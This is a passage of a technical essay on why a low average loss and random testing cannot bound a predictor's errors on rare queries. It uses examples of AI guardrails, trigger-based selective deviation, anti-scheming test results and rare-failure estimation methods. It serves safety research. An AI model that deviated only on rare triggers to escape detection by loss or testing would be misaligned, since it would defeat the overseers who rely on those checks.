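Models can also overstate extreme outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until the trend breaks, such as measles cases and prices during hyperinflation. At long horizons, more capable models did worse because they placed the top of their forecast range too high. Given a series of Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still extended the trend, giving median forecasts about seven million times the actual outcome.

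More capable models looked worse when Merrill and colleagues added up the Brier score over all possible thresholds, but not when they scored the same forecasts at a single conventional threshold. On a single-threshold question such as "Will cases exceed 1,000?", a forecaster who expects 2,000 cases gets the same score as one who expects two million, if both are equally sure that the answer is yes.

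## What does a low average loss say about any single query?

Excess loss is an average over queries, so the rarer a query is, the more weakly the average limits the error on it. The limit is useful for common queries, but for rare ones it can be so loose that it allows almost any answer, and no better inequality can tighten it.

### Most answers are close

Write D(x) for the KL divergence on query x, so that ε = Σₓ π(x) · D(x). Pinsker's inequality holds for each query separately, which means that the probabilities on x shift by at most √(D(x)/2). Averaging over queries gives

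average TV ≤ Σₓ π(x) · √(D(x)/2) ≤ √(ε/2)

The second step is Jensen's inequality. The square-root curve flattens as it rises, so an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. For example, if two equally common queries have divergences of 0 and 0.02 nats, Pinsker's limits for them are 0 and 0.1. These average 0.05, which is less than 0.071, the square root of half the average divergence.

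Equality in the second step requires the same divergence on every query, so the bound is tightest when error is spread evenly. The two forecasters both have an excess loss of 0.0008 nats, for which the bound on the average shift is 2.0 percentage points. The forecaster who nudges every forecast toward 50 percent has an average shift of 1.7 points. The one who is 60 points off on the day of the harbor festival, once in a thousand days, has an average shift of 0.06 points. At the same excess loss, concentrating the error lowers the average shift, so a small average shift is poor evidence that no answer is badly wrong.

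Markov's inequality limits how many answers can be badly wrong. If a share s of queries each had a divergence of at least t, those queries alone would add s · t to the average. Since the average is ε, the share can be at most ε/t. With ε = 0.01, at most 1 percent of queries can have a divergence of 1 nat or more. And since a shift of size d requires a divergence of at least 2d², the share of queries with a shift that large is at most ε/(2d²):

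| Excess loss (nats) | Average shift, at most | Share of queries off by 10 points or more, at most | Share off by 50 points or more, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 50% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 points | 0.5% | 0.02% |

These are respectable guarantees about most queries. But a service that answers a billion queries a day could satisfy the bound in the last row and still be off by 50 points on 200,000 of them, and the inequality doesn't restrict which ones.

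### What the average leaves open on rare queries

Any group of queries with total frequency β contributes β times its average divergence to the excess loss. The other queries can't contribute a negative amount, so the average divergence within the group is at most ε/β. A predictor reaches this limit if it answers every other query perfectly.

Suppose that every query in the group has an answer that is certainly correct, and the predictor gives that answer probability δ. The divergence on each query is ln(1/δ), and the cost to the average is

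β · ln(1/δ)

If the group makes up one query in 100,000 (β = 0.00001) and the predictor assigns the true answer a probability of one in a million, these queries add 0.00001 · 13.8, or about 0.00014 nats, to the average loss. A predictor that reported 50.8 percent for every fair coin would exceed the optimal loss by about as much. But if the queries asked whether an action would cause harm, and harm was certain, an estimate of one in a million would be low enough for almost any guardrail to allow the action.

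An error adds even less to the average loss when the harm is not certain. If the predictor reports a one-in-a-million risk when the true risk is 10 percent, the divergence is 1.06 nats. On the same group, that adds 0.00001 nats, about a thirteenth as much as when the harm is certain.

The two factors in the formula behave very differently. The cost is proportional to the frequency of the group but depends only on the logarithm of δ. Making the denial a thousand times stronger, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises the cost by half. Making the group a thousand times rarer cuts the cost a thousandfold. Setting the cost equal to ε and solving for δ gives exp(−ε/β), the lowest probability that the predictor can give the truth throughout the group. For an excess loss of 0.001 nats:

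| Frequency of the group (β) | Average divergence allowed (nats) | Lowest probability of the truth across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The guarantee from a low average loss disappears quickly as a group's share of queries falls below the excess loss, ε. To guarantee anything about a group that makes up one in 100,000 queries, a developer needs an excess loss well below 0.00001 nats.

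The group can be any set of queries, including all queries that share some trigger. A single query is usually far rarer than the groups in the table. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens (word fragments). At most a billion of those sequences can each make up a billionth or more of all queries, so nearly every possible query is rarer than that.

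When β is zero, a deviation of any size δ adds nothing to the training loss. β might be zero for a query about a machine that nobody had built when training ended. The predictor will still return a probability, which depends on how the network generalizes from other queries. It may generalize well, as networks often do, but a low training loss alone doesn't establish that.

### Why testing rarely settles it

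A test on random queries can't reveal errors on a rare group of queries if it includes none from that group, whether the tester counts wrong answers or measures the average loss. A test of n random queries misses a group of frequency β with probability (1 − β)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nβ). For a one-in-100,000 group, a test of 10,000 queries misses the group about 90 percent of the time, and it takes about 300,000 queries to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

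By the same arithmetic, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n after n independent tests with no failures, since a rate that high would produce no failures 5 percent of the time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of a model trained not to scheme that found no instance of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.11 percent. Similarly, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra gives a figure of 0.0 percent for one of its tests.

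More data would help with any particular group, but statisticians have shown that no amount of data yields a useful guarantee for every possible query without some assumption about how queries relate to each other. The clearest version of this result concerns prediction intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. Even if such statements are right for 95 percent of patients, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right more often for older ones.

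The average guarantee is easy to get with a method called split conformal prediction. The doctor fits any model to some of the patients and measures its errors on, say, 99 others. The interval for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of those 99 errors. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, this patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces wide intervals.

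Now suppose the doctor wants 95 percent coverage for every individual patient, whatever the population is like. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this, because any method that does must give intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact description has zero frequency.

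Suppose we changed the drug's true effect only for people whose measurements are almost identical to one patient's. If that range of measurements is narrow enough, the data almost certainly include nobody in it, so the method would receive the same data and return the same interval. That interval must cover the changed effect as well as the original one. Since the change could be of any size, the interval has to be unlimited.

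A weaker aim is 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Requiring 99.5 percent coverage on average is enough to achieve this. At most 0.5 percent of patients then get a wrong interval, and even if they all belong to one such group, they make up at most 5 percent of it. That bound is 0.5 percent divided by one tenth, the same calculation as ε/β. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that guarantees this coverage for every group of that size can produce intervals with a substantially shorter expected length.

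A weaker guarantee can cover a limited family of groups named in advance, such as patients with similar measurements. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) surveys other guarantees of this kind. They are practical, but they protect only against errors concentrated in the groups someone thought to check.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a predictor that gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions, because the interval "yes or no" always covers the truth, but the tampering argument still applies. Data can't rule out a sudden change on queries they don't contain, so a guarantee for each query needs an assumption that links that query to others. The Scientist AI's prior supplies such links. But a network trained on a limited number of queries has to approximate the posterior, and guaranteeing its accuracy on other queries requires a separate assumption.

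### LawZero's guarantee and its caveat

*Safety from Honesty* makes that assumption explicit. It calls an answer a failure of epistemic caution if the predictor is confident in a way the posterior doesn't support. At ρ = 0.1, this means reporting less than 5 percent when the posterior is above 10 percent, or more than 95 percent when it is below 90 percent. Proposition 4.14 states that the share of deployment queries with such failures shrinks to zero as training compute grows.

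Every failure at level ρ involves an error of more than ρ/2 (here, 5 percentage points). Under the convergence assumption described earlier, the share of deployment queries with errors above any fixed size goes to zero. The failures are among those queries, so their share goes to zero too. The proof depends almost entirely on that assumption, which gives no rate of convergence.

If the excess loss is known, Markov's inequality limits how many answers can be failures. A failure at ρ = 0.1 has a divergence of at least kl(0.10‖0.05), or 0.021 nats. If the excess loss is 0.0001 nats, measured against the posterior on deployment queries, at most 0.5 percent of answers can be failures. That is a decent guarantee for a weather service, but whether it is good enough for a guardrail depends on which answers fail.

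This is why Bengio and colleagues caution that rare overconfident answers may remain. In Remark 4.15, they call the guarantee "distributional" and compare the queries that still get such answers to experiments that probe an untested regime and overturn a well-established theory. Such queries become rarer as training continues, and for safety-critical uses they suggest being conservative, for instance by using wide confidence intervals.

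One way to make a guardrail conservative is to add a margin. If the predictor's errors are below one percentage point on nearly all queries, a guardrail meant to block risks above 5 percent can block everything reported above 4. This works well against small errors on many queries, but it doesn't protect against the rare queries where the error is larger. If a harm is certain to happen and the predictor reports its probability as one in a million, the guardrail would allow it under any margin a designer is likely to choose.

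### Learners that may decline to answer

Another response is to let the predictor withhold some answers. In selective classification, a system answers only when some measure of its confidence is high enough. Its coverage is the share of queries it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those queries. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off between them. A designer can fix the acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize risk.

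A system may have to leave many queries unanswered to keep its error rate low. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. They could guarantee an error rate of 2 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, but the system answered for only about 60 percent of the photographs.

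Even that 2 percent is an average over the answered photographs, so the system could be wrong on every photograph of a rare kind. Abstaining helps most when the system has low confidence in its wrong answers. A predictor that assigns the true answer a one-in-a-million probability on some group of queries is extremely confident on that group, and a rule based on its own confidence will let those answers through. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a similar weakness, because it can return "no prediction" when the estimated harm of answering is too high, but that estimate comes from the predictor.

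In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh set a much stricter standard. Their learner may say "I don't know" and then see the correct answer, but every answer it gives must be right. Researchers judge it by how often it abstains.

Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct and the learner doesn't know which. It can answer only when all the surviving rules agree and abstain otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so the learner never makes a mistake and abstains at most 1,023 times. A learner that is allowed mistakes can instead follow the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes and never abstains.

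To guarantee a correct answer whenever it gives one, the learner here may have to abstain up to 1,023 times, whereas ten mistakes would have been enough if mistakes were allowed. The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be on the list. If any rule is possible, the learner has to abstain on every query it hasn't seen before, much as the doctor's interval had to become infinite. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes compromises that permit a fixed number of mistakes. It also drops the assumption that some candidate rule is perfect, and measures the learner against the best available rule instead of against the truth.

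### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Testers can also try to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to observe. Yang and colleagues distinguish work on unusual inputs, where an unusual query may reliably produce a failure, from work on unusual outputs, where an ordinary query may produce one in only a tiny share of random samples. Selective deviation mainly involves unusual queries.

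Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied unusual queries in transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough that estimates could be checked. They asked how often a random input would make a chosen word the model's top prediction. The inputs came from eight distributions, and the 256 chosen words had true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found those frequencies by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the words even once.

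They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the word, samples mostly from those, and then scales down the weight of each input that produces the word by how much the search raised its probability. If the search makes a type of input 100,000 times more common than it really is, each one counts as a hundred-thousandth. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate even when no sampled input produces the word. One version splits the network's internal state on each input into a part that favors the word and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This turns n inputs into n² artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the word. Both families beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

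Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark for the comparison described earlier, and found the input searches less reliable than that ranking suggests. For the rarest words, the searches often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected their estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which would be unknown in a real deployment. Extrapolation avoided the zeros, but its overestimates were largest for the rarest words. For a safety test, a false zero is the worse error because it can make an unsafe model look safe.

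In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a given harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They then used the queries with the highest p in a small test to forecast the highest p in a much larger deployment. To do this, they plotted the logarithm of the share of queries above each value of p against −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which is also used to study record floods, predicts that the far end of this plot is nearly straight for many distributions, so they fitted a line to the ten highest points and extended it.

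With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested for specific harmful outputs, 72 percent of forecasts were that accurate, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

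These results hold when the deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, since Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two. The straight line is also an assumption of the kind the tampering argument requires, linking the worst query to the ten worst that testers have seen. A failure that builds gradually from mildly risky to very risky queries should follow the line, but one with a sharp trigger might leave the ten highest points unchanged, and the forecast would then miss it.

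Researchers have made faster progress in estimating how often a model gives a rare output to a query the tester has already chosen. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal states to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. They could estimate probabilities of harmful output around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the changes safety training had made to a model until failures became common, then worked back to the rate for the safety-trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labeled samples were enough for rates near one in 100,000.

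Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by training an altered copy of the model to produce them. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, and reported that it was much more efficient than plain sampling. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient, even counting the training of the copy. They used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

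For a predictor that reports probabilities, these techniques solve the easier half of the problem, because a tester can already read the predictor's answer to any given query. The tester still has to find the rare query on which that answer is wrong, and to know the right answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the structure of the network, without running it on particular inputs. The usual approach, adversarial training, looks for inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them, so it may not work against a model that misbehaves only on inputs that testers can't produce. So far, estimating from structure works best on wide networks with random weights, where the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) outperformed sampling. That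 method does not yet work on trained language models.

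## How does a small loss per token add up over a long answer?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called autoregressive generation. Developers usually report log loss per token, but users care about the whole answer. Over a thousand tokens, a small excess loss per token can add up to a very different distribution of answers.

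### The chain rule

Write y₁, y₂, …, y_H for the H tokens of an answer to query x. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) · P(y₂|x, y₁) · … · P(y_H|x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

The model's probability Q(y|x) factors in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ln[P(y|x)/Q(y|x)] is the sum of the log ratios at each token. To get the KL divergence between the whole answers, we average this sum over answers drawn from the correct distribution P. Take the term for token h. If we hold the prefix fixed (the query and the first h − 1 tokens) and average over the next token, we get the KL divergence between P and Q at that prefix. Averaging over correct prefixes then gives the chain rule:

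KL for the whole answer = Σ_h (average, over correct prefixes, of the KL at token h)

Splitting the forecast for rain, snow and dry weather into "precipitation or not" and "rain or snow" was a two-step case of this rule.

The rule is exact and doesn't require the tokens to be independent. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

### Three ways to lose about ten nats

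At 10 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound allows a total variation distance of 0.99998 between the correct answers and the model's. How large the distance really is depends on where the error lies:

| Where the error lies in answers of 1,000 tokens | Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess loss per answer (nats) | Distance between whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token: the model gives 57% to a token with an even chance | 0.01 | 10 | 0.97 |
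| One decisive token: the model gives the only correct token a one-in-a-million chance | 0.0138 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| One query in 100: every token of the answer is off by 1 nat | 0.01 | 10 | at most 0.01 |

Each token in the first row can be pictured as a coin toss. Correct answers contain about 500 heads and the model's contain about 570, each with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone who attributed every answer with more than 535 heads to the model would be right almost 99 percent of the time, even though no single token's probability is off by more than 7 percentage points. Whether this matters depends on the task, because slight changes in word choice across a thousand tokens make an answer recognizable as the model's without making it wrong.

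In the second row, the model predicts 999 tokens perfectly but gives a one-in-a-million chance to the correct token that decides the answer, such as the "not" in "this is not safe to mix with bleach". It almost always gets that token wrong, but its average loss is only 0.0138 nats per token. A model that gives the decisive token even odds is wrong half the time and loses only 0.0007 nats per token. If the error occurs only with a trigger that appears in one query in 100,000, even the one-in-a-million case adds just 0.00000014 nats per token, averaged over all queries.

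The third row shows that a few terrible answers can account for all of a large divergence per answer, so most answers need not shift much.

The limits for rare groups of queries also apply to long answers, but ε must then be the excess loss per answer, so the limits are much weaker than they would be with the per-token loss. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has an excess loss of 1 nat. A group that makes up a tenth of all queries could then have a divergence of 10 nats per answer, which is enough for the predictor to give the correct answer a probability of 0.0045 percent for every query in the group.

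### Correct text and the model's own text

The chain rule averages over correct prefixes, and so does the training loss, because developers compute it on human-written text. But when the model generates an answer, each prefix contains tokens the model chose itself.

Suppose correct text never contains a certain kind of slip, but the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of making it at every token. This adds about 0.0001 nats per token to the loss. About 9.5 percent of 1,000-token answers will then contain at least one slip, the same chance as in 1,000 separate samples. Because correct text never contains the slip, the training loss doesn't depend on what the model writes after one. The model might correct itself or produce nonsense for the rest of the answer.

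Log loss therefore limits how often a model leaves the correct text but not what it does afterward. If a selective deviation were triggered by a phrase that only the model writes, the loss would include a penalty for writing the phrase but nothing for what followed it.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, studied this problem before language models made it prominent. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on a share e of the steps along the expert's path, and one mistake can spoil every later step. In a run of H steps, there are H chances to make the first mistake and up to H steps left to spoil, so the number of bad steps can grow as H² · e. With one mistake per 10,000 steps and 1,000 steps in a run, the average is roughly 50 bad steps per run if a mistake spoils all the later steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes don't spread. Ross and Bagnell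 proved in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur. The effect is called error amplification, because small errors lead a system into unfamiliar situations where it makes more errors. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that it is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

### When the model class contains the truth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that error amplification is not inevitable. Their learner chooses, from a fixed class of candidate models, the one with the lowest total log loss on n complete sequences. By the chain rule, this is the model that gives those sequences the highest probability, so the theorem can treat a whole sequence as a single outcome. If one of the candidates is exactly correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

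D² ≤ 2 · ln(number of candidates / δ) / n

D² is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all whole sequences. It ranges from 0 to 2, and D is at least as large as the total variation distance. Unlike KL divergence, D² stays small when a model gives probability zero to something extremely rare.

The length H doesn't appear in this bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0037, so the distance between whole answers is at most 0.061, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. Length can still affect the bound through the number of candidates. If every position had its own predictor, the number of candidates would grow exponentially with length. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, avoid this growth by using the same parameters at every position.

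The guarantee is stronger for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the score for a whole sequence lies between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most 4D² below the expert's, or 1.5 percentage points in the example. The imitator's mistakes don't compound in this bound because the two follow the same path until the first step at which the imitator would act differently from the expert. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the imitator chooses the actions, and disagreeing can lower the score by at most 1.

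Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy other networks with the same architecture, so the imitator could represent the expert exactly. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, they varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between imitator and expert hardly grew with length, and in the game it shrank. The gap grew in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert, and a measure of the complexity of the expert's network also rose with length.

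A more general version of the theorem lets training end above the lowest loss available in the class and adds twice the gap to the bound on D². This gap is measured over the whole sequence, so a fixed loss per token makes the bound grow with the length of the answer. The bound is independent of length only if the gap per answer stays fixed. A gap of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds 20 to the bound, and since D² never exceeds 2, the theorem then guarantees nothing. Keeping the added term below 0.01 at that length would require a gap below 0.000005 nats per token.

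The bound also averages over queries. A model that answers one query in 100,000 completely wrongly, and everything else perfectly, has a D² of 0.00002. Ruling out such a model among a million candidates takes about 1.8 million sequences under the theorem. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the same calculation requires about 10¹⁵ sequences. Networks often generalize much better than this count of settings implies, but the theorem provides no practical guarantee about rare queries.

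### When the model class is wrong

A finite network can't represent the distribution of human text exactly, so the assumption that one candidate is correct fails for real language models. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found cases in which the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is at most a small number s. Training with log loss picks a candidate whose squared distance is of order s · H, where H is the number of tokens in the answer, until it levels off at a constant. This happens even with unlimited data.

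A simple example shows how. Suppose that correct answers are again sequences of fair coin tosses, and that the class has only two candidates:

- Model A is perfect except on one query in 1,000, where it gives each correct token a hundredth of its proper probability. That costs 4.6 nats per token on those queries, or 0.0046 on average.
- Model B gives heads 54.5 percent on every toss, which costs 0.0041 nats per token.

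B has a lower log loss than A at every length. Yet B's distance from the correct distribution is about 0.11 for ten-token answers and 0.85 for 1,000-token answers, while A's never exceeds 0.001. B's distance grows with length because its error affects every answer a little, whereas A's error is confined to a few answers that are already as wrong as they can be.

Someone who asks ordinary questions would want A, but someone worried about rare catastrophes might prefer B. Log loss favors B, the cautious choice, only because the bad queries are common enough. If they were ten times rarer, A would add just 0.00046 nats per token to the loss, and log loss would clearly favor it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result like this second case. One of its two candidates is slightly wrong on common queries, and the other is exact on those but badly wrong on rare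 ones. With probability at least one quarter, training selects the second candidate, however much data it has. So when no candidate is correct, log loss can favor a predictor whose error is concentrated, even without a hidden goal.

Rohatgi and colleagues improved log loss in two ways, by training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them, and by mixing in the correct probabilities where a teacher model can supply them. Both changes help, but a factor of H remains, so the error still grows with length. They then proved that no method that fits the positions one after another can avoid this factor, even when given the exact correct probabilities. In the worst case, such a method's squared distance is of order H times that of the best candidate.

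The theorem covers only classes that, unlike transformers, have a separate predictor for each position. In the example that proves it, the best candidate's squared distance is 2^−H for an answer of H tokens. For 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so even an error 20 times as large is tiny. The theorem shows how large the ratio between the two errors can be, but not that a class with a good candidate leads to bad answers.

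Methods that evaluate whole sequences can avoid the barrier. One of them, the ρ-estimator, compares each candidate with every rival by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a complete sequence. It passes that ratio through a function that always lies between −1 and 1, so no single sequence can dominate the comparison. At any length, the selected model's squared distance is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But the method requires searching over pairs of models, which is impractical for large networks. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with length.

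The ρ-estimator would be a poor remedy for rare deviations. With enough data it would favor Model A, because limiting the influence of each sequence also limits the penalty for failing badly on one query in 1,000. An objective that protects typical long answers from accumulated error can therefore penalize error concentrated in a few answers less than log loss does.

### Good answers can remain available

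Developers often let a model try a question several times. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker, such as a program that tests code, selects the best. This works if the model is likely enough to produce at least one good answer in N attempts, even if most attempts fail.

Chen and colleagues measure this with a coverage profile. They draw a query and an answer from the correct distribution. The coverage failure at N is the chance that the model gives that answer at most 1/N of its correct probability. They prove that when this chance is low, best-of-N sampling succeeds with somewhat more than N samples, and that when it is high, best-of-N sampling fails on at least one task.

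KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q), while the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is large. The three cases in the table above have similar KL divergences but very different coverage. At N = 1,000,000, coverage fails for about a fifth of answers when the error is spread over every token. It fails for all answers when the model gives the decisive token a one-in-a-million chance, and for at most 1 percent when the error affects only one query in 100.

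The divergence alone gives only a weak guarantee. With N samples, the failure rate is at most KL/(ln N − 1), where KL is the divergence in nats, so with 10 nats and 1,000,000 samples the limit is 78 percent. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take more than 10⁴³ samples. Because the divergence grows with the length of the answer, the number of samples this bound requires for a given failure rate grows exponentially with length.

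Chen and colleagues prove that training with log loss can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is enormous, provided the model class contains the true distribution. Their simplest example is a yes-or-no event so rare that it never occurs in the training data. The best fit to the data gives it probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Yet coverage fails only when the event happens, and by the 3/n rule for tests without failures, its probability is probably below about 3/n, where n is the number of training examples.

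The experiments tested the idea on small transformers that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had 8, 16 or 24 layers of four nodes between a start and a target, and many of the nodes were dead ends. In 94 percent of the graphs, only one path worked. In another 5 percent, several worked, and a complicated rule based on the whole graph determined which one the model should copy. In the remaining 1 percent, the correct path was a random choice among 16. The models trained on 512,000 examples, too few to learn the harder graphs.

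At the end of training, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage failure didn't depend on the number of layers, and best-of-N sampling succeeded at every length. The growth in divergence came from the harder graphs. These made up only 6 percent of the total, so they could add at most 6 percentage points to the coverage failure.

That helps someone who wants solutions to typical problems, but it relies on ignoring a small group of queries. Deviating on one query in 100,000 changes the coverage failure by at most 0.001 percentage points. Coverage also depends only on whether good answers remain available. If a model put half its probability on harmful answers to every query, the probability of each good answer would halve, but the coverage failure would be zero for every N above 2. Half of that model's answers would be harmful, though it would still do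 well if a reliable checker filtered them out.

A second experiment showed that lowering the average loss can make a model worse on a minority of queries. In this experiment, 90 percent of the graphs followed one rule for choosing the path, 10 percent followed the opposite rule, and the model couldn't tell which kind it had been given. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model lost the minority's paths as it fit the majority's more closely. A developer who tracked only the average loss would have missed this decline on a tenth of the queries. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was also not the best one for best-of-N sampling.

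### Guarantees for a window of text

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, do not assume that the model class contains the true distribution. They ask whether a test could distinguish the model's next k tokens from real text, rather than comparing whole answers. The test, called a distinguisher, takes a prefix of real text and the k tokens that follow it, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if a bracket is left open or a calculation contains an error. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and how often it does so for real ones, averaged over all positions and all real prefixes.

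The chain rule and Pinsker's inequality already limit this advantage to at most √(k · ε/2) for a window of k tokens with an excess loss of ε nats per token. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.07 for a single token and 0.32 for 20 tokens. From 200 tokens on, it is 1 or more, so it no longer restricts the advantage.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem can be used without knowing the excess loss. It applies to recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. A developer trains one network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then trains a slightly larger one. If the larger network improves the loss by less than a²/(4k) nats per token, where k is the window length in tokens, no distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time has an advantage above a over the smaller network. For a window of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.000006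 nats per token.

The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of a, we can reduce the probability of the k-token blocks it flags and rescale the rest, which lowers the model's loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. The modified model fits into the slightly larger network, so training that network would have lowered the loss by at least as much. If the loss drops by less than that, no such distinguisher exists. The loss can't keep falling by that much as the network grows, so if we pick the starting size at random from a large enough range, training two networks is enough to rule out such a distinguisher at least 90 percent of the time.

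The required network size grows polynomially with the window and with the size of the distinguishers, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the theorem requires training to find the true minimum at each size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The network may also need far more time per token. For a window of ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the theorem allows a slowdown by a factor of about 10,240 to the power 1,000, even if we set the unspecified constant in the exponent to one.

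Some slowdown of this kind is probably unavoidable. One of Cao and Vempala's examples is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A small network can check the answer by multiplying, so a model that passes this test on large numbers must be able to factor them, and most experts believe that no ordinary computer can do that efficiently.

The theorem covers some of the model's own text, because the model itself writes all k tokens after the real prefix. It therefore rules out any frequent error that a small network could recognize within those k tokens. It doesn't rule out errors that take longer to become apparent, or that only a larger network could detect.

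A guarantee can also miss rare errors, because the advantage is an average over prefixes. If a model deviates only after a trigger that precedes one position in 100,000, even a perfect detector has an advantage of at most 0.00001. A guarantee of 0.01 allows an advantage 1,000 times as large, so it doesn't rule out this deviation. A developer could require a guarantee below 0.00001, but the bound on the network's size grows with the fourth power of the precision, so the bound would be at least 10¹² times as large.

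## Can a small shift in probability reverse a decision?

A small shift in probability can reverse any decision that depends on whether the probability passes a threshold, if the shift moves the reported probability across that threshold. The damage from a reversal depends on the stakes, so it is limited when the stakes are limited.

Suppose the payoff from an action depends on the outcome, and the best and worst payoffs differ by R. Replacing the correct probabilities P with the reported probabilities Q moves a total share TV(P, Q) of probability from some outcomes to others. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the expected payoff by at most R per unit moved, so

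|expected payoff under P − expected payoff under Q| ≤ R · TV(P, Q)

If a fruit seller's takings vary by up to $1,000 with the weather, a forecast at a total variation distance of 0.02 from the true probabilities gets the expected takings wrong by at most $20.

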